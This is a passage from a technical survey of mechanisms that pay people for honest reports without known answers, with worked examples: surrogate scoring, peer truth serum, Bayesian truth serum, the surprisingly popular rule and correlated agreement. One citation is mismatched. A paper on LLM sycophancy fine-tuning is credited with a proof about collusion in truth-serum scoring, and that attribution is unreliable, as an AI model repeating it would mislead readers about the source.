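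Overall, the surrogate scores were about 20% too low, which made forecasters look better than they were. Shared mistakes could cause this, because forecasters who read the same news will agree even when the news is misleading. Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation. They suggest multiplying the scores by a constant such as 1.25, which would not change anyone's best report but cannot correct a bias that favours some forecasters over others.

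To be useful for comparing forecasters, surrogate scores need only rise and fall with the true scores. Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two within each dataset, and it exceeded 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets under all three scoring rules. Averaged over the datasets, 40% of the forecasters in the top 10% by surrogate score were also in the top 10% by true Brier score. Random selection would get 10% right, so the surrogate scores help identify the best forecasters, but most of the forecasters they place in the top 10% are not in the true top 10%.

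Liu and colleagues ran the same test on four other mechanisms: correlated agreement, determinant mutual information, Witkowski and colleagues' proxy scoring, and the *peer truth serum*, which pays for matching a peer and pays more when the shared answer is rare. All four reached correlations above 0.5 in about half of the datasets, but surrogate scoring reached every level that Liu and colleagues report (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9) in more datasets than any of them. Its lead was clearest under the Brier score and smallest over proxy scoring. Liu and colleagues do not claim that it is the better mechanism overall. The three alternatives other than proxy scoring reward correlation between yes-or-no answers. They were not designed to recover a Brier score and had to be adapted to probabilities.

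Surrogate scoring's lead also depended on having plenty of forecasts. The full datasets averaged between 18 and 1,301 answers per question. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with random samples of forecasters that left only four or five answers per question, every mechanism did worse. Only surrogate scoring had correlations above 0.5 in more than half of the datasets, but proxy scoring now reached 0.8 and 0.9 more often than surrogate scoring under the Brier and logarithmic scores. This is probably because proxy scoring only averages the forecasts on each question and has no error rates to estimate.

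The choice of mechanism seems to matter little for at least one practical purpose, deciding whose forecasts to combine. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested all five mechanisms on 14 datasets from the same three projects. With each mechanism, they ranked the forecasters without using any outcomes, then averaged the forecasts of roughly the top tenth on each question. The result was more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the differences between the five mechanisms were not statistically significant.

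### Paying people by surrogate score

None of the forecasters in these datasets were paid by surrogate score, so re-scoring their forecasts shows how well the method measures accuracy, but not whether people would report honestly if their pay depended on their surrogate scores.

*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey that did pay people according to their surrogate scores. The survey opened the project, mentioned earlier, that collected confidence scores for scientific claims. It asked what share of social science claims would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, overall and by field and period. The 226 people who completed it competed for $960, with $80 each for the six best surrogate scores and smaller prizes down to 24th place. These scores could be calculated without replication results, whereas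 prizes in a parallel prediction market could be paid only after those results were in.

The survey had no comparison group paid in another way, so we cannot tell whether the payments made anyone more honest. The prizes also weakened the theoretical case for honesty. The guarantee concerns an agent's expected score, but these participants needed a high rank to win, and a forecaster can improve her chance of ranking high by making forecasts bolder than her beliefs.

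The team also used the scores to combine the survey answers, with mixed results. The version based on the Brier score predicted that 31% of all claims would replicate. The version based on ranks and the plain survey average both gave 49%, and the prediction market gave 47%. The method may have been a poor fit for these questions, because it needs many yes-or-no questions on which one answer is clearly more common. The survey asked twelve questions about percentages, and people expected most of those percentages to be near one half.

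Later rounds dealt with individual claims. The project's best-performing measure predicted 78% of replication outcomes correctly, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The project ran both surveys and markets, so this figure does not show how well surrogate scoring works on its own.

The surveys also drew coordinated responses, which violate conditional independence. Charles Twardy, one of Gordon's co-authors, wrote in an online comment that in the eighth round the team had discovered a coordinated "attack" that accounted for about a third of the surveys. The attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though its effect would have been smaller than the team had feared.

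## How can one person's report be scored against another's?

A designer cannot estimate error rates from a handful of reports on a single item. But she can still pay each agent by comparing the agent's report with that of one other agent, called the *peer*, if she knows something about what agents expect each other to report.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest payment of this kind is *output agreement*, which pays a fixed sum, say $1, if the two reports match and nothing otherwise. If everyone in the running example is honest, any one report is "high" on 78% of items and both reports are "high" on 66.6%, so an observer who sees "high" expects her peer to say "high" with probability 0.666/0.78 = 0.854. An observer who sees "low" still expects her peer to say "high" with probability (0.78 − 0.666)/0.22 = 0.518. She would therefore earn an average of 51.8 cents by reporting "high" and 48.2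 cents by truthfully reporting "low".

Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement discourages her from complaining. Such a reward can also discourage experts from giving the right answer. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so someone who knows both facts does better by answering Florida.

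Output agreement works if each agent thinks her own answer is the one her peer is most likely to give. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs *self-dominating*. They expect these beliefs when people observe exactly the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given time. But a dissatisfied buyer of a popular product may reasonably conclude that she got a bad sample, and still expect her peer to be satisfied.

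### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by scoring the forecast that each report implies. In the running example, a designer who knows the prior and the error rates treats "high" as a forecast of 0.854 that the peer says "high", and "low" as a forecast of 0.518. Under the Brier score, the payments are:

| | Peer says "high" | Peer says "low" |
|---|---|---|
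| Agent says "high" | 0.979 | 0.271 |
| Agent says "low" | 0.768 | 0.731 |

An observer who sees "low" expects a score of 0.518 × 0.768 + 0.482 × 0.731 = 0.750 if she reports honestly. If she reports "high", she expects 0.518 × 0.979 + 0.482 × 0.271 = 0.638. An observer who sees "high" expects 0.875 if she reports honestly and 0.763 if she lies. Lying lowers either observer's expected score by the squared gap between the two forecasts, (0.854 − 0.518)², or about 0.113.

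Honesty is therefore a *strict* equilibrium, meaning that if the others are honest, an agent who lies expects to earn less than if she told the truth. The argument works for any strictly proper rule, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's report. This condition is called *stochastic relevance*. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) note in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium without it. The agent doesn't have to do the calculations herself, but she must trust the designer to do them correctly. She must also trust her peer to be honest, because other equilibria exist, including one in which everyone writes "high".

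### Covering the cost of effort

An observer who never looks at the item does best by always reporting "high", which earns her 0.823 on average. Looking and reporting honestly earns 0.848. If the effort of looking carefully costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, the extra 0.025 is too little to make it worthwhile. But multiplying every payment by the same number increases the reward for looking and leaves honesty optimal. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always makes looking worthwhile if the others also look and report honestly. Here it has to be slightly more than 20. A multiplier can also outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer's wish to help a friend's restaurant, if the designer knows an upper limit on what helping is worth to the reviewer.

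With a multiplier of 20, the designer pays about $17 per report, and an observer who never looked would still receive most of that. The designer can pay less by subtracting an amount that depends only on what the peer says. The agent can't influence that amount, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentive to look. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) recommends subtracting the smallest payment in each column of the table. After scaling, the remaining payments are about $4.25 when both say "high", $9.29 when both say "low" and nothing when they disagree. The average cost falls to $3.82 per report.

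So with two possible answers, Miller and colleagues' scheme amounts to output agreement with unequal payments. It pays more for agreeing on "low", which compensates an honest agent for the smaller chance of a match.

### What the designer must know

The payments depend only on the two implied forecasts, 0.854 and 0.518. The designer can calculate both from how often one report is "high" and how often two reports are both "high", which is less information than surrogate scoring requires. She doesn't need to know how often observers are wrong or whether good items outnumber bad ones, because worlds that differ only in these respects lead to the same payments.

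Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary probabilities from past ratings. A website could group its old products by their share of "high" ratings, and use the relative size of each group as the prior probability that a new product belongs to it. This assumes that past raters were honest and that the new product resembles the old ones. If raters' priors may differ from the designer's, Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters to report their priors too, ideally before they examine the item.

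An agent may also know something about her peer that the designer does not. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who has some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the designer asks only for her own opinion, she may shift it towards what she expects a computer scientist to say. They propose asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view, so that she has no useful information left unreported.

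### When the designer's prior is wrong

Under the Brier score, an agent's best report is the one whose implied forecast is closer to her actual belief. She switches from "low" to "high" when her belief passes the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is 0.686 when the designer has the right numbers. The observers' actual beliefs, 0.518 and 0.854, are on either side of this midpoint.

Now suppose the designer thinks only 30% of items are good, when the real figure is 80%. She calculates that "high" implies a forecast of 0.64 and "low" a forecast of 0.33, so the midpoint drops to 0.49. The observers' beliefs are now above the midpoint whether they see "high" or "low". An observer who sees "low" therefore does better by writing "high", and the designer receives "high" on every item.

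This is a large error, and the scheme can tolerate smaller ones. If the designer in the running example has the right error rates, their estimate of the share of good items can be anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.97 without giving observers a reason to lie. But this range depends on how informative the signals are. If observers were wrong 40% of the time in both directions, their two beliefs would be 0.545 and 0.571, and the designer's estimate would have to be between about 0.74 and 0.86.

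In 2007, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed a robust version, which searches for payments that keep honesty optimal for every set of beliefs within a chosen distance of the designer's. Frongillo and Witkowski later showed that the original method with a quadratic rule such as the Brier score already gives the greatest possible protection of this kind. The quadratic rule puts the switching point halfway between the two forecasts, so agents' beliefs can differ from the designer's by up to 0.168 in either direction. The logarithmic rule would put it at 0.705, leaving a margin of only 0.149 on the "high" side.

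### Paying more for rarer answers

Agents who share a prior may still disagree about how much a single observation should change their minds. Suppose a cautious observer sees "low" and lowers her estimate that her peer will say "high" only from 0.78 to 0.70. Her estimate is still above 0.686, so Miller and colleagues' payments would lead her to report "high".

The *1/prior* payment avoids this by moving the switching point to the prior. It pays 1/R(x) if both agents report x, and nothing if they disagree, where R(x) is the prior probability that an agent reports x. In the running example, agreeing on "high" pays 1/0.78 = 1.28 and agreeing on "low" pays 1/0.22 = 4.55. The cautious observer expects 0.30 × 4.55 = 1.36 for writing "low" and 0.70 × 1.28 = 0.90 for writing "high". Honesty gives the highest expected payment to anyone whose observation moves her belief in the right direction, even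 slightly.

Faltings and colleagues' peer truth serum uses this payment with a published running tally of past reports as R. The designer needs to know the agents' prior approximately, but not how each agent updates it. Faltings and colleagues consider this an important advantage because they know of no realistic setting where everyone would update the same way.

Their mechanism requires beliefs to be *self-predicting*, which means that seeing an answer must raise its probability by a larger factor than that of any other answer:

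Pr(peer says x | I saw x) / Pr(x) > Pr(peer says y | I saw x) / Pr(y), for every other answer y

With two possible answers, this holds whenever seeing an answer makes an agent expect it more from others. The dissatisfied buyer can meet this condition even if she still thinks most people like the product. With three or more answers, it can fail. Frongillo and Witkowski give a numerical example with prior probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95% for answers a, b and c. Suppose an agent sees c and updates to 2%, 1% and 97%. She then expects a score of 0.02/0.01 = 2 for reporting a and only 0.97/0.95 = 1.02 for reporting c truthfully.

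They constructed another payment that handles this case. If an agent reports x and her peer reports something else, she pays 1/(1 − R(x)). Her expected charge is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 for reporting c and 0.98/0.99 = 0.99 for reporting a, so she does best by reporting honestly. But this payment also works only if agents' beliefs meet a certain condition, and other sets of beliefs will violate it.

### Correcting the tally

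The peer truth serum can also fail if R is far from the agents' prior. In the running example, honesty is an equilibrium as long as R("high") is between 0.518 and 0.854. Below that range, agreement on "high" pays so well that everyone writes "high", and above it everyone writes "low".

These false reports can correct the tally. Suppose it starts with one invented report of each kind, so that R("high") is 0.5. Observers write "high" whatever they see, which raises R("high") into the honest range, and honest reports then move it towards 0.78. A tally that starts too high would come down in the same way. This works only if the agents' beliefs about what people usually see are more accurate than the tally.

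In *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017), the designer instead searches for a suitable R by trying different values on successive groups of agents and measuring how often their reports disagree. In the running example, two honest observers disagree on 22.8% of items, while observers who all give the same answer never disagree, so more disagreement suggests more honesty. The designer increasingly uses the values that produce the most disagreement, but occasionally tries the others in case early results were misleading.

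Radanovic and Faltings prove that the expected number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so their share shrinks towards zero. They also prove that when the designer knows this little, no mechanism that collects only answers can make the number grow more slowly than that. The designer needs to try values that are close enough together for at least one to fall in the honest range. Of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, only 0.7 would work here.

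But disagreement is a fragile measure of honesty, since two people answering at random disagree half the time. Radanovic and Faltings allow for some random reports, but they assume these are equally common for every value of R. If a particular value of R led more people to answer carelessly, the designer could mistake their carelessness for honesty.

### Which payments can work

With two answers, each of these payment schemes comes down to a single switching point. Only the relative size of the prizes matters:

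| Scheme | Prize for agreeing on "low" if agreeing on "high" pays $1 | Belief above which "high" pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | $1.00 | 0.50 |
| Miller and colleagues, Brier score | $2.18 | 0.686 |
| 1/prior | $3.55 | 0.78 |

Output agreement fails in the running example because its switching point is below both of the observers' beliefs. Any switching point between 0.518 and 0.854 would work.

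Frongillo and Witkowski extended this picture to any number of answers. With three answers, an agent's belief about her peer's report is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one answer. A payment scheme divides the triangle into regions according to which report pays best. Honesty is an equilibrium if each signal always leads the agent to a belief in the region where reporting that signal pays best.

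Expected payments change linearly with beliefs, so the borders between regions are straight lines. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that the regions must form a *power diagram*. A power diagram has one point for each answer, and each belief is assigned to the point with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a fixed amount specific to that point. They also prove that every power diagram corresponds to a payment scheme. A designer who knows roughly where agents' beliefs fall after each signal can therefore work out whether any scheme based on one peer's report would make them honest. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) provides a linear program that checks whether a given set of regions forms a power diagram.

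Frongillo and Witkowski also show that every scheme that pays an agent by comparing her answer with one peer's is equivalent to Miller and colleagues' method with some proper scoring rule. However, the implied "forecasts" may include numbers below 0 or above 1.

All of these schemes need some knowledge of agents' beliefs. Suppose two agents with different priors both think a peer will answer a, b or c with probabilities of 60%, 15% and 25%, one after seeing a and the other after seeing c. Both expect the same payment from any given report, so no scheme that asks only for their answers can make honesty strictly best for both.

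## Can respondents supply the missing prior themselves?

A designer who collects only answers has to know something about what respondents expect each other to say. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec published in 2004, gets this information by asking each respondent for her own answer and a prediction of what share of respondents will give each possible answer. A diner might write "bad" and predict that 40% of diners will write "bad". The designer then needs to know only the list of possible answers.

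### The two parts of the score

A respondent who gives answer k scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, and yⱼ is the share that she predicted for it. ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer j, which is the nth root of the product of all n predictions. The logarithms are natural, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the designer chooses.

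The first part, the *information score*, is positive when her answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted and negative when it is less common. The second part, the *prediction score*, is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, so she does best by reporting the shares she expects.

In the running example, an observer who sees "high" predicts that 85.4% of observers will say "high", and one who sees "low" predicts 51.8%. If there are very many observers and all of them are honest, the information scores are:

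| | Item is good | Item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "high" | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "high" | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Information score for "high" | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Actual share of "low" | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean of predictions for "low" | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Information score for "low" | −0.50 | 0.73 |

An observer who sees "low" believes the item is good with probability 0.36. If she says "low", her expected information score is 0.36 × (−0.50) + 0.64 × 0.73, or about 0.28. If she says "high", it is about −0.41. An observer who sees "high" expects 0.04 for saying "high" and −0.40 for saying "low".

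### Why a minority answer can pay

The observer who sees "low" expects only 48.2% of the others to agree with her, so output agreement would give her a reason to switch. Under the truth serum, her incentive depends on how that 48.2% compares with other people's predictions. Others who saw "low" will also predict 48.2% for "low", while those who saw "high" will predict only 14.6%, so the average prediction will be below her own estimate whatever the mix. She therefore expects "low" to be more common than people predicted and "high" to be less common.

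This happens because her own impression is evidence about what other people saw, and only some of them share that evidence. A person with an unusual opinion can know it is unusual and still think others underestimate how many people hold it.

The full proof turns the information score into a forecast of the truth. Pick one other respondent, the peer. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the information score is the average, over all possible peers, of log(x̄ₖ / the peer's prediction for k). In a very large honest crowd, x̄ₖ equals the probability of signal k given what the item is really like. Bayes' rule then gives

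x̄ₖ / (peer's prediction for k) = Pr(truth | peer's signal and k) / Pr(truth | peer's signal)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the peer's belief in the truth would grow if the peer also learned of a signal k. Only the numerator depends on the respondent's answer. She in effect submits a forecast that combines the peer's signal with the one she reports, and receives the logarithmic score for it. The rule is proper, so she wants that forecast to match her actual belief, which it does when she reports her real signal. For example, if an observer saw "low" and her peer saw "high", the item is good with probability 0.63. Reporting "low" submits that forecast, while reporting "high" submits 0.97.

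Nobody has to look up the truth to calculate this score, because the actual shares already reflect it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Prelec's result assumes infinitely many respondents who share a common prior, receive conditionally independent signals, and care only about their scores. It also assumes that different signals lead to different predictions. Under these conditions, honest answers and honest predictions form a strict equilibrium. Prelec notes that the result also holds for a large enough finite crowd.

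The common prior is a demanding assumption here, because respondents have to turn it into sensible predictions. If everyone finds the second question too hard and writes 50%, the information score just rewards common answers. An observer who sees "low" then expects −0.37 for reporting "low" and −0.11 for reporting "high", so she has a reason to lie.

Honesty is not the only equilibrium. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) describes it as the only strict one apart from permutations of the answers. For example, if everyone who sees "high" says "low" and vice versa, with predictions to match, the scores stay the same because the formula treats all answer names alike.

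There are also non-strict equilibria. If all respondents toss a fair coin and predict an even split, each answer has an information score of zero and nobody gains by doing anything else. Honest observers in the running example score 0.095 on average. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proves more generally that, in large groups, respondents who agree in advance on a common answering rule cannot earn a higher information score than honest ones.

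However, when α is 1, respondents' scores add up to zero whatever they report, because the information and prediction scores cancel across the group. The designer then knows her budget in advance, but the group as a whole earns nothing extra by being honest. With α at one half, honest observers would average about 0.047, compared with zero for coin-tossers.

### A version for three people

The original serum can fail badly in a small group. The finite version adds an imaginary answer of each kind before calculating the shares, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three people, it scores an observer against the answer of one other person at a time, so every answer gets a share of at least one third. A rare answer will then usually look surprisingly common. In the running example, an observer who sees "high" expects an information score of −0.28 from each such comparison if she is honest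 and 0.75 if she says "low".

With these numbers, answering honestly is her best strategy only if the group has at least 12 members. This threshold depends on the prior, so a designer who doesn't know the prior cannot tell whether the group is large enough.

Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, solve this problem for questions with two answers. Their version asks the same two questions but works for any group of three or more. To score an agent, the designer picks a peer and a third person, and does the following:

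1. She takes the peer's prediction y, the share of people the peer expects to say "high".
2. She moves it up by δ if the agent said "high" and down by δ if the agent said "low", where δ is half the distance from y to the nearer end of the scale.
3. She treats the result as the agent's forecast that the third person says "high", and gives it a Brier score.
4. She adds a second Brier score for the agent's own prediction, also judged against the third person's answer.

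Witkowski and Parkes call the second step "shadowing", because it produces a shadow forecast that the agent never stated. The agent controls only the direction of the move. The table shows the effect of the moves in the running example. Its last two columns give the probability the agent would assign to the third person saying "high" if she also knew what the peer had seen.

| Peer saw | Peer's prediction | Moved down | Moved up | Belief if agent saw "low" | Belief if agent saw "high" |
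|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.854 | 0.781 | 0.927 | 0.679 | 0.884 |
| "Low" | 0.518 | 0.277 | 0.759 | 0.345 | 0.679 |

As each row shows, the peer's prediction always lies between the agent's two possible beliefs. The prediction uses one signal, and the agent's belief adds a second, which pulls it up if she saw "high" and down if she saw "low". She therefore wants the forecast moved in the same direction, and she doesn't need to know which row she is in. An agent who saw "low" expects a score of 0.77 from the shadow forecast if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. One who saw "high" expects 0.88 if she is honest and 0.85 if she lies.

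The size of the move hardly matters, but the scoring rule does. Under the Brier score, the agent's best answer switches when its belief crosses the midpoint between the two forecasts, which here is exactly y. Under the logarithmic rule, the switching point would be somewhere else, and an agent whose belief fell between that point and y would have a reason to lie.

The robust version has practical advantages even in larger groups. Total scores stay between 0 and 2, so nobody has to pay. In the original serum, a forecaster who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives receives an infinite penalty. A pollster can also score people in groups of three and publish results as she goes, whereas with the original serum she must keep all answers secret until the end.

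But it loses some of the original's protection against joint misreporting. If everyone says "high" and predicts that 100% will say "high", each person gets the maximum score of 2, compared with an average of about 1.70 for honest observers in the running example.

### More than two answers

Moving a prediction up or down makes sense only when there are two answers. For more than two, *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) uses the 1/prior payment but replaces R with the share that the peer predicted for the matching answer, so the designer no longer has to estimate R. The agent also receives a proper score for her own prediction, as before.

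An honest agent who sees x expects her peer to say x with some probability. A peer who says x will have predicted x with that same probability, because the two share a prior and saw the same thing. Her expected payment for the answer is therefore exactly 1. In the running example, an observer who sees "low" but says "high" expects only 0.518/0.854, or about 0.61.

Radanovic and Faltings also give an example with three answers. An agent who sees the first answer expects her peer to give the three answers with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Agents who see the second answer predict 60% for it, and agents who see the third predict 50% for it. The first agent's expected score is 0.3/0.3 = 1 if she answers honestly, 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 if she gives the second answer and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if she gives the third. Honesty gives her the highest expected score, even though she thinks her peer is most likely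 to give the second answer.

This works if nobody expects an answer more strongly than the people who saw it themselves. With a common prior, that is the self-predicting condition that the peer truth serum relies on. It can fail in unremarkable cases. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers' impressions are distributed as follows:

| | Product is good | Product is bad |
|---|---|---|
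| "Excellent" | 20% | 10% |
| "Fine" | 60% | 10% |
| "Poor" | 20% | 80% |

"Fine" is stronger evidence of a good product than "excellent", perhaps because some buyers call everything excellent. A buyer who thinks the product is fine therefore expects 18.6% of others to say "excellent", while buyers who say "excellent" predict only 16.7%. She expects to score 0.186/0.167 = 1.11 if she writes "excellent" and 1 if she truthfully writes "fine".

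Schemes of this type need some such condition. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with three or more answers, no scheme that scores answers and predictions separately can make honesty an equilibrium for every way agents might update their beliefs. The original serum, which also scores them separately when the crowd is very large, relies on conditional independence to restrict how agents update.

*Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014) removed the extra condition for small groups with a mechanism that scores each person's answer and prediction together. It penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions. Under a common prior, two people who saw the same thing should predict the same shares, so someone who lies about their answer but predicts honestly risks a mismatch.

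All of these versions demand a lot from respondents when the list of answers is long, because each person has to predict the share of respondents who will give each one. Mechanisms that compare reports across many similar questions can work without these predictions.

### Picking the answer instead of paying people

The same two questions can also be used to find the right answer when the majority may be wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. This rule combines answers but does not pay respondents.

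Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In one study, 67% of respondents said yes. But respondents had predicted on average that 77% would say yes, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer, at 33% against a predicted 23%. "No" is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this expected most others to get it wrong, while people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. The rule can also pick the majority's answer. When the same people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes against a predicted 59%, so the rule chose "yes", which is correct.

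To see why this should work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Respondents know these two figures but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is below all their predictions if Philadelphia is not the capital and above them if it is. With two possible answers, the share of people who choose the correct one always exceeds the average prediction of that share, provided that respondents reason this way and some of them get the answer wrong.

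Confidence ratings cannot replace predictions of how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions do differ, because ideal respondents predict that between 71% and 86% of people will say yes to the first question and between 25% and 50% to the second.

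Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, images of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia, where most predictions were close to an even split and the rule seldom overturned the majority. The art results show that the rule can help without relying on a few people who know the answer. Expensive works are rare, so people who are unsure sensibly guess low, and majority voting counts this shared reason for caution again with each person's vote. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

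The rule can fail even on a yes-or-no question if people misjudge each other. Suppose that 10% of the public believes a false rumour, and people guess on average that 5% do. The rule would classify the rumour as true. Ideal respondents would know how many people believe such rumours when they are false, but real ones may not. Respondents can also manipulate the result by predicting a low share for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to their truth serum scores.

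With three or more possible answers, the rule has no guarantee even for ideal respondents, because several answers can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore use the predictions to find the group of voters who gave the highest probability to the correct answer, and choose the answer that group voted for. This method can also fail. In their counterexample, one group gives the answers a, b and c probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and votes for a. A second group gives them probabilities of 45%, 55% and 0%, and votes for b. If a is correct, the second group gave it a higher probability than the first did, so the method wrongly chooses b.

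Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead of votes. Everyone states how likely each answer is, and some people also forecast the average of these statements. In the running example, observers think the item is good with probability 0.923 or 0.364, and they forecast averages of 0.841 and 0.654. If G is the average belief when the item is good and B the average when it is bad, then

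0.923G + 0.077B = 0.841

0.364G + 0.636B = 0.654

The solution is G = 0.87 and B = 0.53. The designer checks which of these is closer to the actual average. With more possible answers, she needs as many forecasters as answers, and their beliefs must differ enough for the equations to have a single solution.

This procedure did better than both majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule in an experiment on forecasting the price ranges of NFTs, a type of digital collectible. It allows some correlation between people's errors, but most pairs of respondents must still be close to independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues say this would be a poor assumption for political questions where everyone relies on the same few noisy news sources.

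## What changes when each person answers many similar questions?

A student in an online course usually marks several essays, and a paid crowd worker may label hundreds of photos. If the questions are alike, a designer can estimate from the answers how often two agents would agree by chance, so she doesn't need a prior or anyone's predictions.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, introduced a payment of this type for yes-or-no questions. They had crowd workers in mind, who form a judgement only because the job requires it and so need a reason to look at the item at all. The payment compares an agent with a peer in two ways:

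- She gains 1 if their reports match on a question that both answered.
- She loses 1 if her report on another question matches her peer's report on a third question.

The agents don't know which questions the designer will use for which comparison.

Two agents who write "high" on everything always match, so each gains 1 for matching on the same item, loses 1 for matching on different items, and earns 0. If both observers in the running example are honest, their reports match with probability 0.666 + 0.106 = 0.772 on the same item and 0.78² + 0.22² = 0.6568 on different items, so each earns 0.772 − 0.6568 = 0.1152 on average. An agent who always writes "high" while her peer is honest matches with probability 0.78 in both cases, so she expects to earn 0.

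Each report is as likely to count towards the gain as towards the loss. An observer should therefore write "high" only if her peer is more likely to say "high" about this item than about items in general. After seeing "low", she puts the probability that her peer says "high" about this item at 0.518, compared with 0.78 for items in general, so she writes "low". The switching point is still 0.78, as under the 1/prior payment, but the designer no longer has to know that number because the peer's other reports supply it.

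An agent who never looks earns nothing on average, so the designer can reward effort cheaply. If looking costs the agent the equivalent of 50 cents and the designer scores every report in this way, she has to multiply the scores by slightly more than 4.3, and she pays barely more than 50 cents per report on average. However, an agent can then be fined more than $4 for a single report. A designer who cannot fine people has to add that amount to every payment, which makes the method more expensive than the cheapest version of Miller and colleagues' scheme.

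### The delta matrix

The payment works because two honest agents agree on the same item more often than on different items. Shnayder and colleagues describe this excess with the *delta matrix*, which has an entry for each pair of signals:

Δ(i, j) = Pr(agent sees i and peer sees j) − Pr(agent sees i) × Pr(peer sees j)

A positive entry means that the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. In the running example:

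| | Peer sees "high" | Peer sees "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees "high" | 0.666 − 0.6084 = 0.0576 | 0.114 − 0.1716 = −0.0576 |
| Agent sees "low" | 0.114 − 0.1716 = −0.0576 | 0.106 − 0.0484 = 0.0576 |

Every row and column sums to zero. The value 0.0576 is f2 − f1², which the formulas for estimating error rates divide by, so honesty earns little when error rates are hard to estimate.

Shnayder and colleagues' mechanism, *correlated agreement*, uses only the signs of these entries. A pair of reports scores 1 if its delta entry is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer pays the score for two reports on the same question minus the score for two reports on different questions. With two possible answers and positively correlated signals, this payment is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

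To find the expected payment, add up the delta entries of all the signal pairs that lead the agents to make a pair of reports that scores 1:

| What the two agents do | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.0576 + 0.0576 = 0.1152 |
| At least one always gives the same answer | 0 |
| Both swap "high" and "low" | 0.1152 |
| Only one swaps "high" and "low" | −0.1152 |

The last two rows show that honesty is not a dominant strategy here. An agent whose peer swaps the answers does best to swap them too.

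### More than two answers

When questions have more than two possible answers, one could keep Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and reward only exact matches. Shnayder and colleagues show that this works if the signals are *categorical*, meaning that seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. This is plausible when people say whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks.

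This assumption is less plausible for grades. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5 may also expect her peer to give it a 2 more often than usual. If only exact matches count, two graders can earn more by writing 1 whenever they think the grade should be 1 or 2. Correlated agreement removes this incentive by treating a 1 and a 2 as agreement.

Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 questions from 17 online courses, for which students had submitted 325,523 assessments of each other's work. Signals were categorical for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more. They estimated this from the submitted grades, assuming that those grades roughly reflected what the students thought.

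### Informed and strong truthfulness

Honesty can be an equilibrium and still pay less than another pair of strategies, so Shnayder and colleagues compare it with every pair the agents could use. They call a strategy *uninformed* if the agent's report doesn't depend on her signal.

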